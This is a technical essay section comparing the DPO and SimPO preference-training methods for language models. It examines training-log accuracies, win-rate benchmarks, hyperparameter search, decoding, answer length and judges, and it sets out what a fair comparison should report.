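Many developers first see an accuracy figure in a training log. In TRL, the library that Lin and colleagues used, it is named "rewards/accuracies", which doesn't specify which reward is used. If the software uses the reward from each method's own loss, as the DPO code described in the previous section does, a DPO curve shows reward accuracy by log ratio and a SimPO curve shows averaged ranking accuracy.

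Two such curves can share a plot only if the labels make this clear, and even then the early part is misleading. At the first step, every DPO reward is zero, so every pair is a tie. If a pair counts as correct only when the preferred response has a strictly higher reward, the curve starts at 0%. If rounding errors break the ties at random, it starts nearer 50%. SimPO's curve starts at the initial model's ranking accuracy, measured with length-averaged log-probabilities. A steep early rise for DPO may therefore show only that the ties have disappeared.

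Training accuracy curves are also noisy. An accuracy of 70% on a batch of 128 pairs, the size that Meng and colleagues used, has a margin of error of about eight points. If training makes more than one pass through the data, later accuracies come from pairs the model has already seen. Held-out pairs are a better basis for comparison.

Training logs may also show the average difference between the two rewards in a pair. This is even less suitable for comparing methods, because it depends on β. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy on a fixed test set hides weaknesses that appear when prompts contain typos or responses change format, so it measures a reward model's confidence, σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), before and after such changes. This can reveal a problem before any ranking changes, but the result depends on the scale of the reward. If the preferred response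 has an average log probability 0.3 higher than the other, SimPO's confidence is 65% with β = 2 and 95% with β = 10, even though the policy and its accuracy are the same.

Developers can compare DPO and SimPO directly on a plot by logging the same scores for both. DPO already computes the policy's summed log probability for each response, so measuring ranking accuracy by average log probability only requires dividing each sum by the response's length. Computing the log ratio for SimPO requires the starting model's log probabilities, which developers can compute once before training and store.

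## Whether win-rate comparisons between methods are fair

A judge who compares two answers sees only their text, so it doesn't matter whether the reward in training was a log ratio or an average, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose between sums and averages. Win rates therefore avoid the main difficulty in comparing accuracies. They also measure answers that the trained model wrote itself.

A win rate depends on more than the training loss. The preference data, tuning, sampling temperature and judge can each change it by several points, and most published differences between DPO and SimPO are no larger than that. A win rate is therefore good evidence about the two losses only if these other conditions are equal, or at least don't favour the winner.

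### SimPO's results in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared the methods in four settings. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw: DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
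| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO is ahead in all twelve comparisons. Meng and colleagues also tested seven other methods, and SimPO's length-controlled win rate was at least 3.6 points above that of the next-best method in every setting.

The raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 have standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so SimPO's lead of 8.3 points on Mistral-Base is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3-Instruct, where SimPO's raw lead is 2.6 points and the standard deviation of the difference would be about 2.0 if the two errors were independent. On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO. Each score comes from one trained model, so none of these figures show how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training with a different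 random seed.

SimPO's lead is also specific to chat. Meng and colleagues ran the same models on six standard tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. DPO's and SimPO's averages differed by at most 0.6 points in each of the four settings, with DPO slightly ahead in three. Differences on individual tests were larger. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO scored higher than DPO on TruthfulQA (59.5% to 53.5%) but lower on the maths problems in GSM8K (31.5% to 38.7%). The model had solved 46.3% of those problems before preference training.

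### Tuning effort

Meng and colleagues argue that earlier research may have underrated tuning and so published baselines that were weaker than necessary. They therefore tuned every method, trying the same four learning rates for each. They also ran preliminary searches over batch size and number of epochs, and settled on values that worked well for all methods.

The rest of the search was less equal, with 48 possible settings for SimPO and only 12 for DPO. Trying more settings tends to raise the best measured score even when none of them is better. If all settings were equally good and each measured win rate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of 12 would come out about 2.0 points too high on average, and the best of 48 about 2.7. Luck would give SimPO an advantage of about 0.7 points, a small part of its lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled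 win rate. SLiC-HF, another method in the same experiments, had 64 possible settings and still scored below DPO on that measure for all four starting models.

It probably matters more whether the search included good values at all. The lowest β that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested values down to 0.001 on UltraFeedback and found the best results below 0.01, at 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. Meng and colleagues had also noticed that a smaller β could improve AlpacaEval 2 results on Mistral-Base, which they attributed to the weak reference model in that setting. DPO's published scores may therefore be lower than a wider search would have found.

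SimPO's first hyperparameter search was also too narrow, at least for Llama-3-Instruct. In the later version of that experiment, Meng and colleagues used β = 10 and γ = 3, both far above the highest values in their original ranges.

Finding good settings for a method can take months. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that DPO came out in May 2023, but that people took until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made it succeed. A comparison before then could have made DPO look like a failure.

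### Decoding

If the choice of sampling temperature favoured either method, it favoured DPO. For Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 with the DPO model, then used the one chosen for DPO with every method. For the two Mistral settings, they copied the temperatures from the configurations of two existing DPO-trained models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO. SimPO might have done still better at a temperature chosen for it.

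Using one temperature for all methods may not be fair, because its effect depends on how concentrated each policy's probabilities are. Suppose one policy gives the two most likely next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the less likely token's probability from 40% to 31% under the first policy and from 10% to about 1% under the second. If that token tends to start a poor answer, the change removes most of the second policy's errors but only about a quarter of the first's. A method whose loss makes the policy more confident can therefore win the comparison at one temperature and lose it at another.

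This choice doesn't arise on Arena-Hard because all methods use greedy decoding there. But greedy decoding also favours some policies over others. Even an ideal DPO policy may assign its highest probability to a poor response, as in the earlier example with β = 4.

### Answer length

SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26% longer than DPO's, which helps to explain why its lead on Mistral-Base falls from 8.3 points to 6.4 when the win rate is controlled for length. On Llama-3-Instruct, where SimPO's answers were slightly shorter, the same correction increases its lead from 2.6 points to 4.4.

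The Arena-Hard win rates in these experiments have no correction for answer length. Meng and colleagues write that SimPO increased answer length on Arena-Hard by only around 5%, but their figures vary a good deal between settings.

| Setting | SimPO's Arena-Hard lead, points | Length of SimPO's answers relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.2 | 11% longer |
| Mistral-Instruct | 4.7 | 4% longer |
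| Llama-3-Base | 7.5 | 25% longer |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1.2 | 5% shorter |

Across the four settings, SimPO's lead over DPO is larger when its answers are longer relative to DPO's. Four settings are too few to establish that length is the cause, and a better answer may also need more words. But Meng and colleagues suspect length bias where CPO beats SimPO on Arena-Hard in the Mistral-Instruct setting, because CPO's answers are much longer and the benchmark doesn't penalise length. The same caution should apply to SimPO's 7.5-point lead over DPO on Llama-3-Base.

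### The judge

Meng and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than DPO in three settings and the same in the fourth. With the older GPT-4 as the judge, their scores were equal to one decimal place in all four. Meng and colleagues conclude that MT-Bench separates methods poorly because it has few questions and grades answers one at a time. That is plausible, but it leaves SimPO's advantage dependent on benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

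The winning method can differ between experiments that use different judges. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO had its largest Arena-Hard lead over DPO on Llama-3-Base. In the POET experiments by Xiao and colleagues, which used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, DPO led SimPO by 5.1 points in that setting. The trained models may also differ, so the judge may not be the only reason for the reversal.

Human votes comparing SimPO with DPO would help settle the matter, but none exist. Meng and colleagues submitted a SimPO-trained version of Gemma-2-9B to Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original model. In September 2024 it was the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They didn't submit their DPO-trained version, so the votes show that SimPO improved the model, but not whether DPO would have improved it as much.

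### Training data and starting model

The later experiment on Llama-3-Instruct shows how much a win rate depends on the preference data. Meng and colleagues kept the starting model but replaced PairRM with ArmoRM as the grader. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO's rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. Both gains were larger than the difference between the methods, though SimPO's gain also reflects new settings.

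With the better data, DPO and SimPO also had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO's 5.5-point lead in length-controlled win rate came from writing answers about 11% shorter. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led by 36.5% to 35.2%. Meng and colleagues conclude that the differences between methods shrink when the starting model is strong and the data is good.

Their results for Gemma-2-9B partly fit this conclusion. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 58.9%, and SimPO scored 58.3%, 59.1% and 58.3% at three learning rates. Reporting only the best SimPO run would show a small win for SimPO, although the other two runs scored slightly below DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, however, all three SimPO runs clearly beat DPO, with length-controlled win rates of 71.0% to 72.4% against 67.8%.

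### A comparison under common conditions

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove as many of these differences as they could. They compared eight methods, including DPO and SimPO, using about 651 GPU-days of computation. Every method started from the same supervised fine-tuned model and trained on the same pairs, with the same batch size, optimiser and number of epochs. They planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method.

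Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, needed changes to fit this scheme. They normally start from a model with no fine-tuning and learn from the preferred responses and the preferences in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate first stage and added a β, which neither method originally had. For Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Someone comparing single-stage ORPO with DPO would have found ORPO 8.6 points worse and might have blamed its loss, but the lack of a separate fine-tuning stage explained the whole difference.

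The easiest task was summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries of 500 posts with those in the dataset. The DPO model won 91.2% of these comparisons and the SimPO model 91.6%, a difference of two summaries. Seven of the eight methods won more than 90%, compared with 35.6% for the fine-tuned starting model. A benchmark provides little evidence about which method is best when almost every summary beats the one it is compared with.

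For chat, the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on UltraChat and then trained them on UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives each method's win rates, in percent, at its best settings. A pairwise loss compares the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes each score up or down separately.

| Method | Loss | 3B: length-controlled | 3B: raw | 3B: Arena-Hard | 8B: length-controlled | 8B: raw | 8B: Arena-Hard |
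|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 |
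| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that, after tuning, all methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. For the 8B model, this understates how well DPO's rivals did, because SimPO, IPO and ORPO each scored above DPO on all three measures. Most of these leads are small enough to be noise. SimPO leads by 0.8 points in length-controlled win rate, where each of the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.77, and by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap. DPO and SimPO can therefore fairly be called similar here. ORPO's lead of 4.9 points in raw win rate is harder to dismiss as noise, since it is more than twice the combined standard deviation.

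The 8B experiment closely resembles the Llama-3-Base setting of Meng and colleagues, which used the previous version of the same model and the same two datasets. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% in their experiment to 26.8% in this one, a gain of 8.6 points. SimPO's rose from 22.0% to 27.7%, a gain of 5.7 points. We would expect DPO to gain more if the earlier comparison had missed DPO's best settings. The model version and other training details also changed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

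The new search was also unbalanced, this time against SimPO. On the 8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried seven values of β for SimPO but only one learning rate, and they fixed γ at half of β, following a recommendation from Meng and colleagues. For DPO, they tried six values of β and three learning rates, having dropped the lowest rate after seeing results decline. SimPO still did slightly better, with 7 settings compared to 18 for DPO.

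They also report the average of each method's three best settings, which depends less on a single lucky run. On the 8B model, DPO averaged 26.2% and SimPO 27.0%, so SimPO's lead is unchanged. ORPO averaged 25.7%, below DPO, even though its best run was the highest of any method. On the 3B model, DPO led SimPO 11.2% to 10.2%.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest pattern in the 8B results is the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods. To illustrate how the two kinds of loss differ, suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the dispreferred one has a score of 1. A pairwise loss, −log σ(3 − 1), is 0.13. ASFT's pointwise loss, −log σ(3) − log σ(−1), is 1.36, because it is small only when the dispreferred response's score is well below zero. If training lowers both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, their ranking and difference don't change, so the pairwise loss stays at 0.13,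 but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63.

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that pointwise training uses up model capacity on score differences between prompts that don't affect how the responses to each prompt rank. Some prompts have high scores for both responses, and others have low scores for both. A pointwise loss pushes the model to even out these levels, so a model with limited capacity has less left for ranking the responses.

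They tested the idea on synthetic data with very small neural networks. When score levels didn't differ between prompts, pairwise and pointwise losses gave equal accuracy. When they did differ, pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, while the largest networks learned the task well with either loss. This resembles the Llama results, where the gap was clear for chat with the 8B model but small for the 3B model and for summaries. The resemblance is suggestive but doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work in a language model. The experiment also can't be used to compare DPO with SimPO, because it uses a single abstract score, under which the two have the same loss.

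Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the gap between the groups could be a coincidence. If the type of loss made no difference, the label "pairwise" could go to any four of the eight methods, and there are 70 ways to choose them. The test computes the difference between the group averages for all 70 groupings and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. For the 8B model, only the real grouping gives a difference that large, because every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014.

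This is the smallest p-value possible with eight methods, however large the gap between the groups. The p-value is the same on all four benchmarks for the 8B model (the fourth is MT-Bench), but these results are not independent confirmations, because the same eight models produced all the answers. On the 3B model, the p-value for the length-controlled win rate is 0.057, or 4 in 70.

On the 8B model, the groups differ by an average of 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate. The best and worst methods in the pairwise group are only 1.4 points apart, although they use three different scores: DPO and IPO use the log ratio, SimPO uses the average log probability, and ORPO uses the log odds of the length-normalised probability. This supports the conclusion that the type of loss matters more than the choice of score.

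The conclusion doesn't hold for every score. In their mathematics experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried a score based on the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Qwen2.5-14B trained with this score and a pairwise loss solved 28.4% of problems on average, compared with 32.8% for DPO. Switching to a pointwise loss lowered the average by only another 0.9 points, so a bad score can do more harm than a pointwise loss. The choice of score is secondary among popular methods, perhaps because researchers have already discarded the scores that work badly.

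### Results without a judge

Math problems have checkable answers, so methods can be compared on them without a judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models on pairs of worked solutions and tested them on six sets of problems. DPO's average score was higher than SimPO's at both sizes, 30.2% against 28.9% at 7B and 32.8% against 31.5% at 14B. At 7B, more than half of the difference came from GSM8K. At 14B, about 70% of it came from MinervaMath, and the two methods were nearly level on MATH500 and AMC23.

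This looks like a small but consistent advantage for DPO. However, SimPO's best β at both sizes was 20, the highest value searched, so a higher one might have done better. DPO's best values, 0.1 and 0.05, were not at the edge of its range.

The same results show that settings can transfer badly between tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 1 for SimPO. For mathematics, the best values were more than ten times as high for both methods, so a comparison that reused the UltraFeedback settings would have tested those settings as much as the methods.

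Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, took the opposite approach and kept conditions nearly identical for all methods. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models to solve GSM8K problems, using pairs of the models' own solutions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li compared DPO with 19 variants and trained each of the 20 methods with five random seeds.

If none of the 19 variants differed from DPO, testing each at a significance threshold of 0.05 would still produce about one false positive on average. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it here to 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, solving 38.2% of the problems compared with DPO's 49.8%.

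Li takes this as evidence that changes to the loss bring negligible gains, but the test could detect only large ones. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, and still didn't meet the test's threshold for significance. Five runs per method are too few to rule out improvements of that size.

SimPO's poor score may also be due to tuning. Li describes training with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, and gives no separate β for SimPO. If SimPO used the same β, its target gap in average log probability was γ/β = 5. To meet that target, the typical token in the preferred response would have to be about 150 times as probable as in the dispreferred one, compared with the 1.1 to 2.2 times required in the experiments by Meng and colleagues. No realistic pair could meet this target. The σ factor in the gradient would stay near 0.6 for almost every pair, so training would not reduce the weight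 on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

On the 7B model, SimPO moved from last place to first, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking, but SimPO's lead over DPO is only 26 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be due to chance. Li also found that an error in the training software had made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs. After fixing it, Li measured a standard deviation of 2.0 points between two DPO runs on the 3B model.

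Even an evaluation without a judge can reward presentation, depending on its scoring rule. The main results count an answer only if it is in the expected format, and under this rule SimPO leads ordinary fine-tuning by 9.4 points on the 7B model. With more lenient scoring, SimPO's result falls by 4.9 points and that of fine-tuning rises by 3.9, which leaves them almost level at about 81% and 80%.

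In 2024, the developers of the open Tulu 3 models tried SimPO alongside DPO and chose length-normalised DPO, the only method in their comparison that beat the starting checkpoint. This supports dividing by length but not dropping the reference model. The result comes from one starting model and one mixture of data, so developers using a different model or data can't assume the same method will work best.

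### What a fair comparison should report

Readers can't judge a comparison that reports only each method's best settings. For each method, researchers should list every combination of learning rate, β and (for SimPO) γ they tried, with its score. Readers can then see whether the best value was at the edge of the range tried, in which case the search should continue. They can also compare the methods at an equal number of settings. With 48 SimPO scores and 12 DPO scores, they can calculate the expected best score from 12 randomly chosen SimPO settings and compare it with DPO's best score.

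The full list also shows both which method has the highest peak and which usually works. A laboratory that can run a long search cares about the peak, but someone who can do only one run needs a method that usually works. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference model were generally less likely to deteriorate under poor settings, although their best results were no better. DPO could therefore be the safer choice for a single run even if SimPO has the higher peak.

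Researchers should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report win rates on another. Otherwise the reported win rate will tend to be too high, because the chosen settings may have scored best partly by luck. They should then train with several seeds at those settings. Suppose repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 18 runs per method. Most researchers can't afford that many runs for large models, but they can still report which differences are too small for their experiment to detect.

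For generation, the simplest fair rule is to try the same set of temperatures for each method and use the separate prompts to select the best one for each. Results for greedy decoding should appear beside those at the selected temperatures. The judge should compare DPO's answers directly with SimPO's, in both orders, as well as comparing each with GPT-4's. The direct comparison is necessary because two methods can have the same win rate against GPT-4 by beating it on the same easy prompts, even if one writes better answers to all the other prompts.

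A fair comparison should report both raw and length-controlled win rates, along with average answer lengths. At least one more judge, from a different developer, should grade the same answers, and people should grade a sample of them. The comparison also needs tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, because a method can raise a model's scores on chat benchmarks while weakening its other abilities.

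Even a fair comparison of DPO and SimPO would not show why one method did better. A higher win rate for SimPO could come from the missing reference model, the division by length, the margin or a combination of these. To find out, researchers need to tune two variants, length-normalised DPO and SimPO with γ = 0, as carefully as the main methods. If length-normalised DPO matches SimPO, as it nearly did on Mistral-Base, the division by length is probably responsible. If it falls well behind, as on Mistral-Instruct, and the tuning was equal, the difference must come from the reference model or the margin.
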